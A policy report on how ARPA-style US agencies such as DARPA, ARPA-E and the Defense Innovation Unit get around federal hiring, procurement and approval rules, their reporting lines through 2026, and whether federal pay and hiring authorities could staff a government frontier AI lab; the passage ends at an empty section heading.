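# ARPA-style agencies and other ways around government bureaucracy, and whether they could run frontier AI development

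## Six organizations and the federal rules they avoid

The United States government has set up several organizations that work outside some of its own rules. The oldest and best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). DARPA pays companies and universities to attempt risky research, and its funding helped produce stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and the internet. DARPA was the model for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which serves the intelligence agencies, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E). Three other organizations found their own ways around the same rules. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit investment firm that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) created to gain access to commercial technology. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys prototypes from technology companies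 for the armed forces. The US Digital Service sent engineers and designers into agencies whose websites and computer systems worked badly.

All six organizations are partly free from the rules on whom a federal office may hire, how it may spend money and who has to approve its decisions. Members of Congress and others have often tried to copy DARPA's model elsewhere, and artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate. The question is whether an organization of this kind could develop frontier AI itself or could only pay somebody else to do it.

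The answer depends on whether the government *funds* AI development or *hosts* it. A government that funds development pays outside companies, universities or laboratories to do the research, and they keep the staff, the computers and most of the decisions. A government that hosts it employs or directs the researchers, controls the computers and the trained model, and decides what to train and what to release. DARPA funds research but performs none directly and runs no laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62 percent of its research and development and universities 18 percent, with most of the rest going to government laboratories, nonprofits and federally sponsored research centers. A DARPA official can cut off a project, but the researchers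 work for the organizations DARPA funds.

Frontier AI development means training and improving the most capable general AI models of the day. It requires researchers and engineers who know how to do this at full scale, and few people do. It also requires a very large computing cluster, with many thousands of specialized chips working as one machine, and the electricity and cooling to run them. A training run can occupy the cluster for months, while staff watch for broken hardware and for signs that the model has stopped learning properly. The model then needs more training and testing before it is fit for use. The finished model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model, so the developer has to protect it from thieves, including foreign intelligence services. After release, the developer runs the model day and night for its users, fixes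 faults and starts on the successor. A grant can pay for part of this work, but a host organization has to do all of it continuously.

### The ordinary rules and what they guard against

Congress and presidents wrote the ordinary rules largely in response to real abuses, so exempting an organization from them removes some protection as well as delay.

Hiring is the clearest case. For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won the White House gave federal jobs to its supporters. In 1881 a man who believed the party owed him a job shot President James Garfield, and in 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act, under which the government began to fill federal jobs by competitive examination. Today an agency that hires through the competitive civil service normally has to advertise the job, assess applicants against stated criteria, give veterans preference and choose from among the best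 qualified. Most white-collar employees are paid on the General Schedule, a national pay table with fifteen grades and a legal ceiling. These rules make it hard for an official to hire a friend or a party loyalist, but they also make it hard to hire an engineer in high demand, because the process commonly takes three months or more and the pay ceiling is far below what leading AI companies pay.

DARPA is exempt from many federal hiring rules when it recruits technical experts. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how its managers "tap" promising young researchers they meet through their work and encourage them to join. This is quick and finds people who would never read a federal job advertisement, but it relies on whom the managers already know. The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that DARPA keeps drawing on the same network of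 researchers, most of them men, and that its ideas could go stale as a result.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchasing, and its main principle is open competition. An agency normally has to publish what it wants, let any qualified company bid, and judge the bids by criteria announced beforehand. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, and a timely protest usually holds up the contract until GAO decides, which can take 100 days. Many larger contracts also require the company to keep its accounts in a form that government auditors can check. These requirements make it harder to steer a contract to a friend, sell one for a bribe, or pad the bill.

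Many companies with other customers decide that government work isn't worth the trouble. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) cites the time it takes to award a contract and the special accounting systems as examples of the "perceived" burdens that make the Pentagon an unattractive customer. Yannuzzi's earlier *In-Q-Tel*, an account of how the CIA founded that firm, reports the Pentagon's experience that smaller companies often refused its contracts because of the extra cost of complying with the FAR. Congress has therefore allowed some agencies to use an "other transaction", a binding agreement that is not a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement and is exempt from most procurement rules.

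Research grants have a different safeguard, peer review. At the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic science, program staff must put proposals before panels of other scientists and choose mainly by the panels' rankings. This keeps one official's friendships or ignorance from deciding who gets public money. But panel review takes months, and critics have long complained that panels prefer safe extensions of known work. DARPA leaves the choice to its program managers, technical experts who conceive and run its programs and usually serve three to five years. According to the Congressional Research Service, a program manager may ask for peer review but doesn't have to, although the manager's office director and the head of the agency must still agree to support the project. In the *ARPA model* of funding research, temporary program managers like these design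 programs, choose the recipients and steer the work, inside an agency exempt from some ordinary rules.

In a large department, a plan may have to get past a division head, an assistant secretary, the budget office and the lawyers before anyone spends a dollar, and any of them can stop it or send it back. These layers of approval exist to catch waste, duplication and commitments that the government should not make. DARPA has few of them, with mixed results. During the Vietnam War it supported work on a "mechanical elephant" for transport in the jungle. The agency's director, Eberhardt Rechtin, called it a "damn fool" project and killed it before Congress could ask questions, so a short chain of command can also stop projects quickly. Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to search a vast database for signs of terrorist plots, got further, and in 2003 Congress restricted its funds after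 an outcry over privacy.

Some of these layers are required by law. A federal agency's chief information officer (CIO) has legal duties over its computer projects, and a December 2014 act strengthened that role. The digital teams that agencies set up with the US Digital Service sometimes worked around CIOs. The State Department's CIO described having limited involvement with the team there, according to Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016). GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) covered four agencies, only one of which had defined the relationship between its team and its CIO. GAO was concerned that CIOs could not be held accountable for projects run by people who did not report to them. By February 2021, the three departments that still had such teams had defined that relationship.

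The exemptions are also narrower than their reputation suggests. Criminal conflict-of-interest law, for example, covers even "special government employees", temporary appointees who may work up to 130 days in a year. They may not take part in matters that affect their own finances. It is unclear whether anyone checks that they comply. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that the Executive Office of the President did not respond when auditors asked for the financial disclosures of staff at the Digital Service's successor.

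### How the six began

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October 1957. On February 7, 1958, the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and Congress authorized it within days. One argument for the agency was that the Army, Navy and Air Force had lost the race to space by competing with one another. Azoulay and colleagues note that after early criticism, ARPA avoided hiring program managers from the services. It oversaw the American space program while the government set up NASA, a civilian agency. By 1960 it had moved on to risky military technology that private companies were not supporting. It added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA, and dropped the word for a few years in the 1990s.

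The CIA planned In-Q-Tel because its leaders had concluded by the late 1990s that they could not match the speed of commercial software companies or attract the same talent. A small team spent four months of 1998 testing the proposal on investors and executives in Silicon Valley and elsewhere, many of whom criticized parts of it. The agency then gave the plan to Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, who set up In-Q-Tel as an independent nonprofit corporation. It became a legal entity by February 1999 and received its first CIA contract in March. That contract was not subject to the FAR and used DARPA's other transactions as a guide, Yannuzzi writes, and In-Q-Tel did not need the CIA's approval for the deals it negotiated. In its first 26 years the firm helped launch more than 800 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

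The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to coordinate the intelligence agencies, wanted a DARPA of its own, and it formed IARPA in 2006 and 2007 by merging existing research offices. AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and intelligence, lists three: the Disruptive Technology Office of the National Security Agency, the National Technology Alliance of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the CIA's Intelligence Technology Innovation Center. According to Bonvillian's *IARPA*, the agency's first director, Lisa Porter, had been a DARPA program manager and tried to reproduce DARPA's strengths. IARPA passes its results to the intelligence agencies and stresses that they, not IARPA, put the technology into the field.

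A committee of the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the government, called for a DARPA-like agency for energy in the report *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*. Congress authorized the agency, ARPA-E, in the America COMPETES Act of 2007, but it received its first funds only in 2009, from the stimulus law that followed the financial crisis. Its task includes speeding up energy technology that industry is unlikely to invest in because it is too uncertain technically and financially. Congress wrote the agency's main exemption into the founding statute. Under the U.S. Code, the director may appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff "without regard to the civil service laws".

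The US Digital Service grew out of the failure of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance site that broke down when it opened in October 2013. The U.S. Digital Service's *2016 Impact Report* (2016) credits a small team of private-sector experts with helping to overhaul the site's design and infrastructure during that first enrollment season. In August 2014 the Obama administration created a standing team of this kind inside the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer who had played a large part in the rescue, became its head. In January 2025 President Trump renamed the service the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, and moved it out of the budget office. A temporary unit inside it closed on July 4, 2026, but GAO notes that the president's order did not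 abolish the wider body.

The Defense Innovation Unit is the youngest of the six. The secretary of defense set it up in April 2015 as the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, with an office in Mountain View, California, because the military increasingly needed technology that start-ups were developing for commercial customers. At first it mostly made introductions. In 2016 it began to buy prototypes through a short competition called a commercial solutions opening, which ends in an other transaction. Its director is also one of the Pentagon officials whom the U.S. Code allows to use a special hiring authority to recruit eminent scientists and engineers. The administration has called the unit's parent, the Department of Defense, the Department of War since September 2025, although an official change takes an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave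 of absence’*).

| Organization | Parent body | Founded | What it does | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Pentagon | 1958 | Funds research | Civil-service hiring rules, for a limited number of technical experts; most procurement rules, when it uses other transactions; compulsory peer review |
| In-Q-Tel | None (independent nonprofit under contract to the CIA) | 1999 | Invests in companies | Civil-service rules, as a private employer; the FAR, under its agreement with the CIA; CIA approval of its deals |
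| IARPA | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 2006–07 | Funds research | Peer review |
| ARPA-E | Department of Energy | 2007 (first funds in 2009) | Funds research | Civil-service laws, for scientific, engineering and professional staff; most procurement rules, when it uses other transactions; many of its department's layers of approval |
| US Digital Service | Executive Office of the President | 2014 | Advises on, repairs and builds software | Competitive hiring, for most of its staff |
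| Defense Innovation Unit | Pentagon | 2015 | Buys prototypes | Most procurement rules, when it uses other transactions; civil-service hiring rules, for some technical experts |

An exemption from federal hiring rules does not always make hiring fast. IARPA's program managers need a high-level security clearance before they can start work, which takes several months and sometimes more than a year. Bonvillian considers this a major disadvantage compared with DARPA and ARPA-E. A secret government AI project would face the same delay, even if the law let it hire quickly.

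### Who does the technical work

Five of the six organizations rely on outside engineers and machines, which bears directly on whether they could host frontier AI development. IARPA and DARPA have no laboratories and do no research themselves. Like ARPA-E, they pay outside organizations to do it. DIU pays companies to adapt commercial technology and show that it works for a military user. In-Q-Tel's founders decided it would not make products for the CIA, which would buy them from other companies under separate contracts.

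Only the Digital Service did technical work with its own staff, and much of that work was advisory. At the launch, The Next Web's *The White House creates a Digital Service team* (2014) reported that direct engineering was not the team's main purpose; that was the job of 18F, a separate software group at the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the government's buying and property. When GAO reviewed 13 Digital Service projects in 11 agencies, it found mostly consulting. Staff checked the quality of other people's work, diagnosed problems, recommended fixes and did some software engineering. A project might last two weeks or several months.

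The team was also small. In 2024 it had about 220 people on terms of one to four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025), and most had been hired under Schedule A, a category of appointments outside competitive hiring. They typically worked on other agencies' systems, often alongside the contractors who had built them. The Digital Service had shown that it could persuade good engineers to take a government job for a few years, but not that it could do the other things a host of frontier AI would need to do.

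## Who they report to, and how that protection is lost

An agency can have every exemption described so far and still lose its freedom to other offices. The department's budget staff control its money, its lawyers work for the general counsel, and another office often runs its contracting. The department's older research bureaus have their own plans and would usually like to have the agency's budget. If the agency's director reports to the secretary, the director can refuse them, and a bureau that objects has to appeal to the secretary. If the director reports to an undersecretary who has other programs to fund, the undersecretary can settle the dispute by taking the agency's money.

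### Six reporting lines

ARPA-E's director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy, which lets the agency avoid many of the department's layers of approval, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Inside the agency, all program managers report to one deputy director. DARPA has roughly ten times the budget but only one more level of management, its six program offices.

DARPA can stay this flat partly because it has no laboratories to manage. The Army Research Laboratory, by contrast, has directorates that are each split into several divisions. An agency that hosted frontier AI development would have a large research staff to organize, so its structure would probably look more like the Army laboratory's. It could copy DARPA's reporting line to senior leadership more easily than DARPA's flat structure.

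DARPA's independence is chiefly from the Army, Navy and Air Force. In the 1960s it kept to early-stage research, which helped it avoid overlap with the services' own projects. It reports to the defense secretary through an undersecretary, though people often describe it as reporting "to the top". In a January 2026 Department of War memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that DARPA would "continue to be aligned" under the undersecretary for research and engineering. DARPA has evidently kept its reputation for independence under this arrangement. No reporting line protects an agency from Congress, however. During the Nixon administration, Congress required all military research money to have a direct relationship to a specific military function, and DARPA's work became more narrowly military.

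IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so it does not report to any of the spy agencies it serves. But that office is a coordinating body whose size and purpose are in dispute. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a plan to cut the office's staff by more than 40 percent.

In-Q-Tel is an independent corporation and answers to its own board. The CIA cannot give it orders but could stop paying it. The US Digital Service had the weakest protection of the six. The Obama administration created it without an act of Congress, and President Trump needed only an executive order to turn it into the US DOGE Service and make its head answer to the White House chief of staff.

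### The Defense Innovation Unit, 2015 to 2023

The Defense Innovation Unit shows most clearly how an agency gains and loses this protection, because its place in the Pentagon has changed so often.

When Defense Secretary Ash Carter created the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015, it reported to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Senior leaders said this weakened its influence, according to *Pentagon CTO says Defense Innovation Unit will remain independent* (Defense News, 2025). In May 2016 Carter replaced the unit's managers and announced that it would report to him. "I can't afford to have everybody do that," he said, adding that the change was meant to show the unit's importance (Air Force Reserve Command, 2016). *Carter Gambles with DIUx Direct Report* (Mehta, 2016) called the change a tacit admission that the first arrangement had not worked.

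The unit lost its direct reporting line soon after Carter left office in January 2017. In 2018 the deputy secretary issued three memos that, among other changes, moved the unit back under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon then revised the unit's charter, the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)* (2016), and described the revisions as "administrative in nature".

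Under the revised charter, the undersecretary appointed the unit's head, chaired the group that reviewed its projects and had to approve its use of contracting powers. The unit could still ask to be excused from a Pentagon regulation, and the official responsible for it had ten business days to decide. If the official refused, the undersecretary could review the refusal. This arrangement could work well if the undersecretary supported the unit.

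Mike Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit until 2022, complained to Breaking Defense (2022) of "benign neglect" by top officials. The unit's funding fell by 20 percent between fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and it lost staff positions to other Pentagon offices. Brown singled out Mike Griffin, the undersecretary when Brown was hired, as "not a big supporter" of its funding. Some lawmakers blamed a later undersecretary, Heidi Shyu. Shyu said she backed the unit "100%" and promised it more money for fiscal year 2024, according to Inside Defense's *Vaunted Defense Innovation Unit nearing inflection point*.

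The budget figures only partly support Brown. According to GAO, funding for the unit and its associated programs rose from $87 million in fiscal year 2022 to $185 million in fiscal year 2023. The unit still reported to Shyu when fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022. Its low place in the hierarchy made it easy to neglect, but evidently did not prevent its budget from growing.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin restored the direct line in 2023, and Congress put it into law that December. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the unit's director is now a principal staff assistant, one of the secretary's senior advisers, and reports to the secretary "without intervening authority". The director may also give the secretary an opinion without any other official's approval. The unit's funding reached $983 million in fiscal year 2024. Congress had added about $589 million of that to the Pentagon's request,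 so by then the unit also had support in Congress.

Under the section of the law that created these rights, the secretary appoints the director, who must have substantial experience in innovation and commercial technology. The section sets no term of office and no limit on dismissal, and it doesn't guarantee the unit a budget.

### The overhaul of January 2026

Doug Beck, a former Apple executive who had led the unit through its growth, resigned in August 2025. Defense One's *DIU leader exits, leaving behind a blueprint for faster tech* (2025) attributes the resignation to political pressure. Pentagon officials had raised concerns about Beck's donations to Democrats, and many people expected him to go because the Biden administration had appointed him. He left even though Republican lawmakers broadly endorsed his work and Hegseth had ordered the rest of the Pentagon to adopt much of the unit's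 approach to buying.

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, took over as acting director less than two years after Congress had removed the undersecretary from the unit's chain of command. Michael told reporters that he was filling in until the Pentagon found somebody, and that the unit was "a separate organization independently created in law". But by December he had confirmed that the unit and the Pentagon's main AI office had been consolidated under him, partly to reduce duplication, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Consolidates DIU, CDAO Under R&E to Streamline Innovation*.

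Hegseth formalized the new arrangement in a memo on January 9, 2026. He named Michael the Pentagon's only chief technology officer and put him in charge of an "innovation ecosystem" of six organizations: DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Strategic Capabilities Office (which finds new uses for existing weapons), the Office of Strategic Capital (which lends to companies), and a center that manages test ranges. Michael is to review the strategy and projects of all six every year.

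Hegseth gave fragmentation as the reason. The Pentagon's innovation offices had become "workarounds built to bypass now-obsolete systems", several competed for the same mission, and companies did not know which to approach. The complaint is fair, since Field (2026), in *Will These Four Defense Innovation Reforms Improve Industry's Lot?*, counts nearly 300 innovation organizations in the department. Even Brown, who had suffered under the earlier arrangement, approved of the new one. "We kind of had 1,000 flowers bloom, and it became confusing," he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.

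The memo split supervision of the Defense Innovation Unit between the secretary and Michael. Hegseth directed officials to make the unit a "field activity", a category for offices that provide a service several branches of the military need, and promised it "operational independence". Its director kept the legal right to report to the secretary. But Michael received "overall supervision" of the unit's administration and resources, including its planning and its budget, which had been the source of Brown's trouble.

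The unit also lost its roles in two coordinating groups. According to GAO, it had chaired the Defense Innovation Working Group and served as executive secretary of the steering group above it. Hegseth abolished both groups and replaced them with a single one that Michael chairs.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the blurred lines between Michael and the organizations under him would cause friction, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (2026). Shanahan also wondered whether a company with a good idea should go to Michael, to Michael's new group or to one of the six organizations. Field worried that Hegseth had ordered officials to end unsuccessful efforts without defining success, which leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever conducts the reviews. But Field did not expect the unit's new status to change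 its contracting powers much, so the extra layer may affect its budget and priorities more than the speed of its deals.

The two men in charge described the result differently in testimony to the same House subcommittee on May 14, 2026. Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, said that the Pentagon had realigned the unit "under my leadership". Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs trader and Marine, had become the unit's director that spring. West (2026), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, emphasized that the unit's head was a principal staff assistant by statute, although he said the unit followed the chief technology officer's strategic direction.

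West also cut the unit's seven technology portfolios to three: drones and autonomous warfare; the "kill webs" of satellites, sensors and command systems that direct weapons; and technologies that promise very large improvements in price, speed or capability. Artificial intelligence, previously its own portfolio, became a tool for all three. West added a military deputy and a team to work with the armed services, and planned to publish scorecards of results. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *In its next chapter, DIU aims to reduce the military's 'cost per kill'* (2026), he said that the unit's new status gave it "permanence within the department".

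Less than three months later, West took leave to run the Pentagon's drone programs. His deputy Travis Metz, a former venture investor, became acting director, the fourth person to run the unit since the summer of 2025. An unnamed official told Vincent that Metz reports directly to Hegseth, as the law requires.

### Patron or statute

Breaking Defense's account of the overhaul attributes all these moves to a change of secretaries. Carter created the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office, and their direct reporting lines date from his tenure, but his successors had no personal stake in them. Only Congress can abolish those lines, but Hegseth will probably be unsympathetic to a director who tries to bypass Michael.

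Most of the unit's history fits this. Carter gave it a direct reporting line without a law requiring one, and it lost that line after he left. Beck had legal backing, but he was out of the job within two years of the law's passage. Michael could run the unit for months as acting director because the law specifies whom the director reports to but doesn't address whether the director may hold another job.

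Still, the January memo shows that the statute gave some protection. An earlier memo had also made the head of the Strategic Capabilities Office a principal staff assistant, and Hegseth rescinded that title in one sentence. He could not do the same to the Defense Innovation Unit, and had to make Michael's supervision subject to its director's legal rights. The Pentagon had moved its AI office, which had also been independent, under Michael in August 2025 simply by announcing it. A law of this kind cannot make an unfriendly secretary listen to a director, but it preserves the director's access, which a friendly secretary can use at once.

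Britain put more of the protection into law. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), its version of DARPA, is a corporation legally separate from the ministry that pays for it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 lets it give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. Parliament also exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act and the ordinary rules on public procurement. Ministers may dissolve ARIA by regulation, but not until 2032, ten years after the act passed.

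ARIA's protection is much stronger than the Defense Innovation Unit's, since the US defense secretary can replace the unit's director at any time. But ministers appoint ARIA's chair and decide how much funding it receives, and the act sets no minimum budget. A hostile government could keep the agency open but give it very little money, and a new Parliament could repeal the act.

Losing this protection is more dangerous for an organization that hosts AI development than for one that funds it. When a secretary cuts a funding agency's budget, the companies and universities it pays lose a customer and can look for others. If a host's budget were cut, its own computers would sit idle and private laboratories would try to hire its researchers. It would need a patron or a guaranteed budget for as long as it wanted to stay at the frontier.

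## Hiring outside the civil service

A government agency developing frontier AI would have to recruit researchers before private laboratories hired them. Federal agencies can already hire outside the competitive civil service in several ways, and Congress first gave DARPA such a power in 1998. These routes are much faster than ordinary federal hiring. They also pay more than an ordinary federal job, though far less than a frontier AI company, and the highest-paying route covers too few people to staff a large laboratory.

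### DARPA's 140 positions

Congress first let DARPA directly appoint scientists and engineers from outside the government as an experiment. It made the power permanent in 2016 and raised the number of positions from 100 to 140 in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science* lets the director fill these positions without regard to the appointment rules in title 5, which governs the civil service. The director can skip advertising the job, ranking applicants, applying veterans preference and assigning a General Schedule grade. An appointment lasts up to four years, and the director may add two more. DARPA's recruiting page, *What is a Program Manager?*, offers a shorter initial term of two years, with a possible extension to four.

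The early results looked good. Nextgov's *Meeting of the minds* (2000) summarizes DARPA's first report to Congress on the experiment, which covered twelve recruits. Three of the twelve had been vice presidents or chief scientists, and one had run a company. The recruits started work an average of 34 days after receiving an offer. In the two previous years, DARPA had taken three and a half to ten months to hire somebody new to government. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the 34 days began with the offer and the older figure seems to cover the whole hiring process. Still, DARPA had removed months of delay for at least some recruits.

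Until December 2024, DARPA could pay only five designated people more than the Vice President's salary. Congress then let the agency pay anyone hired under this authority up to 150 percent of the Vice President's total compensation.

The dollar value of that ceiling is uncertain because the Vice President has two salaries. The official one is $292,300 in 2026, but Congress has repeatedly frozen the pay of senior political officials, and at the start of the year the Vice President could actually receive only $235,100. *Updated Guidance* (Hinton 2025), a memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told agencies to keep using the official rates when calculating pay limits for employees outside the freeze. On that reading, DARPA's ceiling is $438,450. However, the memo does not mention DARPA, and the statute refers to the compensation "payable" to the Vice President, so a cautious lawyer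 might argue for $352,650. The higher figure seems more likely. Under either figure, a recruit cannot get more than the ceiling, because the law forbids bonuses that would take anyone's total pay above the Vice President's salary.

Four other Pentagon offices have the same pay ceiling: the Defense Innovation Unit with 35 positions, the Office of Strategic Capital with 30 for finance experts, the Space Development Agency with 25 and the Strategic Capabilities Office with 20. With DARPA's 140, the whole department has 250 such positions. Congress gave the official in charge of coordinating the Pentagon's AI work five positions, at a lower pay ceiling. That authority expired at the end of 2024, and the U.S. Code showed no renewal as of June 2026.

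### Larger numbers, lower pay

The Pentagon has another hiring authority large enough to staff a laboratory. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, the defense secretary may employ up to 2,500 "highly qualified experts" at a time, also without following the title 5 appointment rules. They must come from outside the civil service and the armed forces, and they may serve for five years, plus one more if the secretary thinks national security requires it.

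Their basic pay can match that of senior-level federal specialists. OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) puts that maximum at $228,000, or $209,600 in agencies without a certified system for appraising such staff. The secretary may add payments, which Congress originally limited to the lesser of $50,000 a year or half of basic pay, and allowed to rise slowly with wages. Total pay may not exceed the Vice President's official salary of $292,300. The whole department shares these positions, and the Pentagon also has to use them for the retired generals and admirals it pays to advise at war games. An AI host inside the Pentagon would therefore need the secretary's support to get a few hundred of them, which is another reason it would matter whom the host reports to.

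The U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—energy* exempts up to 120 ARPA-E staff from the civil service laws and lets the director pay private recruiting firms to find technical staff. Program managers serve terms of up to three years, renewable by the director, and the section sets no term for the others. Basic pay is capped at $228,000 and extra payments at $25,000, so a recruit could earn at most $253,000. The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* gives the Energy Department's under secretary for science a similar power to hire up to 60 people for particular projects, with the same cap on basic pay.

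### Staff on loan

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can also borrow people from universities, federally funded research centers, some nonprofits, and state, local and tribal governments, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency may extend it for another two. There is no general limit on how many people an agency may borrow.

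An agency can borrow someone under either of two legal arrangements. It can appoint the person without following the competitive hiring rules, in which case the U.S. Code's *Assignments of employees from State or local governments* entitles them to ordinary federal pay, which on the General Schedule stops at $197,200 in 2026. Alternatively, the person can come "on detail", staying on the home institution's payroll and keeping its benefits, while the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. OES, a federal office that evaluates government programs, has had people on loan for anything from 5 percent of their time to all of it.

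A detail avoids the federal pay ceiling because the home institution sets the salary. In principle, a rich nonprofit could pay an AI researcher several times what DARPA offers and lend that researcher to the government for four years. But universities seldom pay that much, and for-profit companies cannot lend staff under the act, which rules out nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model.

In 2014, Congress tried to fill this gap for DARPA with a pilot program that lets private-sector staff with critical research experience work there temporarily (U.S. Code, *Pilot Program on Assignment to Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*). The program is apparently still in use, since a USAJOBS posting for a federal personnel specialist lists familiarity with a private-sector program of this kind. It could bring in a few people from AI companies, but they would have an obvious interest in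 helping the company they came from.

### Citizenship, clearance and company shares

None of these routes exempts a recruit from the rules on security and conflicts of interest. DARPA requires program managers to be US citizens and able to get and keep a security clearance. ARPA-E's job posting *Program Director*, the agency's title for a program manager, requires citizenship, a background check and financial disclosure. The citizenship rule alone would exclude many of the people who have built frontier models, because the leading American laboratories recruit heavily from abroad. Waiting for a clearance can also cancel out the months saved by the special hiring authorities, as it does at IARPA.

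Company shares are a harder problem. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars government employees from taking part in matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of any organization with which they are negotiating for a job or have an arrangement to return. A professor on loan usually has to stay away from the university's own grant applications, but a researcher from an AI company may have most of his or her wealth in that company's stock.

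Suppose such a researcher owns $3 million in company shares when joining a federal agency. The researcher first has to disclose them. The agency's ethics lawyers can tell the researcher to stay out of matters that affect the company, recommend a waiver, or require a sale. At an agency that funds research, staying out is often practical, since a colleague can judge the company's bid. It would be much harder at a host, where senior staff would decide whose chips to buy, whose tools to use, and whether to release a model that competes with the company's own. Ethics lawyers would probably tell most of the senior staff who held such shares to sell them.

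A federal employee who has to sell shares can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the capital gains tax if the money goes into Treasury securities or diversified funds. The employee must get the certificate before selling, and special government employees aren't eligible. If the company is privately held, its employees can usually sell only when it permits or arranges a sale. A researcher who resigns normally loses any shares that haven't vested. The old employer can't make up the loss, because section 209 of the same code forbids outsiders to supplement a federal salary in return for government work, with exceptions for some staff on loan.

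Some restrictions continue after the job ends. Former officials may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific contract or grant they worked on. Those whose basic pay was above roughly $197,000 also count as senior and generally may not lobby their old agency on an employer's behalf for a year after leaving. Nearly every AI researcher hired near the top of the special pay scales would fall into that group. Former officials can still return to industry, but these rules limit what they can do for a company that sells to the agency.

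### What a frontier AI company pays

AI companies do not publish what they pay senior researchers. The best-sourced substitute is an average for OpenAI's whole staff. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, citing financial data the company had shown investors.

That average leaves out salaries and cash bonuses. It includes sales and office staff, which probably makes it too low for a senior researcher, though a few very large awards may pull it up. The $1.5 million figure also depends on the company's valuation, and employees may have to wait years to turn their stock into cash. Other companies may pay less. The top of the market is far above the average. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

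With $1.5 million as a rough figure for one senior researcher, the comparison looks like this.

| Route | Positions | Longest service | Highest total pay, 2026 | Yearly pay for 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA experts | 140 | 6 years | $438,450 | $87.7 million |
| Highly qualified experts | 2,500 across the Pentagon | 6 years | $292,300 | $58.5 million |
| ARPA-E staff | 120 | 3-year renewable terms for program managers; none set for others | $253,000 | $50.6 million |
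| Loan, with a federal appointment | No general limit | 4 years | $197,200 | $39.4 million |
| Loan, on detail | No general limit | 4 years | Set by the home institution | Varies |
| OpenAI, average stock only | None | None | $1.5 million | $300 million |

OpenAI's average stock award is 3.4 times the most DARPA can pay and more than five times the pay ceiling for highly qualified experts. Even if the award were worth half as much to a researcher, $750,000, it would still be 1.7 times DARPA's maximum, before adding OpenAI's salary.

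DARPA could not hire all 200 people because it has only 140 positions to fill under its authority. Filling them all at the top rate would cost $61.4 million a year, and giving them all to AI researchers would leave none for program managers in other fields. A host could combine the authorities, hiring perhaps a few dozen leaders on DARPA's terms and everyone else as highly qualified experts. Most of the team would then be on the lower pay scale, alongside colleagues earning up to 50 percent more.

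The government could afford to match the companies' pay. Raising the total from $87.7 million to $300 million would add about $212 million a year, or 6 percent of the $3.5 billion that DARPA received in fiscal year 2021, and the computers for frontier training would cost much more than that. The difficulty is political, because Congress would have to approve paying each of 200 federal employees about five times the Vice President's official salary.

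ARPA-E's original statute let the director pay technical staff "at a rate to be determined by the Director", with no stated maximum. Congress added the present ceiling in 2011, about two years after the agency received its first money. Congress could pass a similar law for an agency developing frontier AI, but it could add a ceiling just as quickly, and the agency's best-paid researchers would then have the most reason to leave.

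### Whether mission and prestige make up the difference

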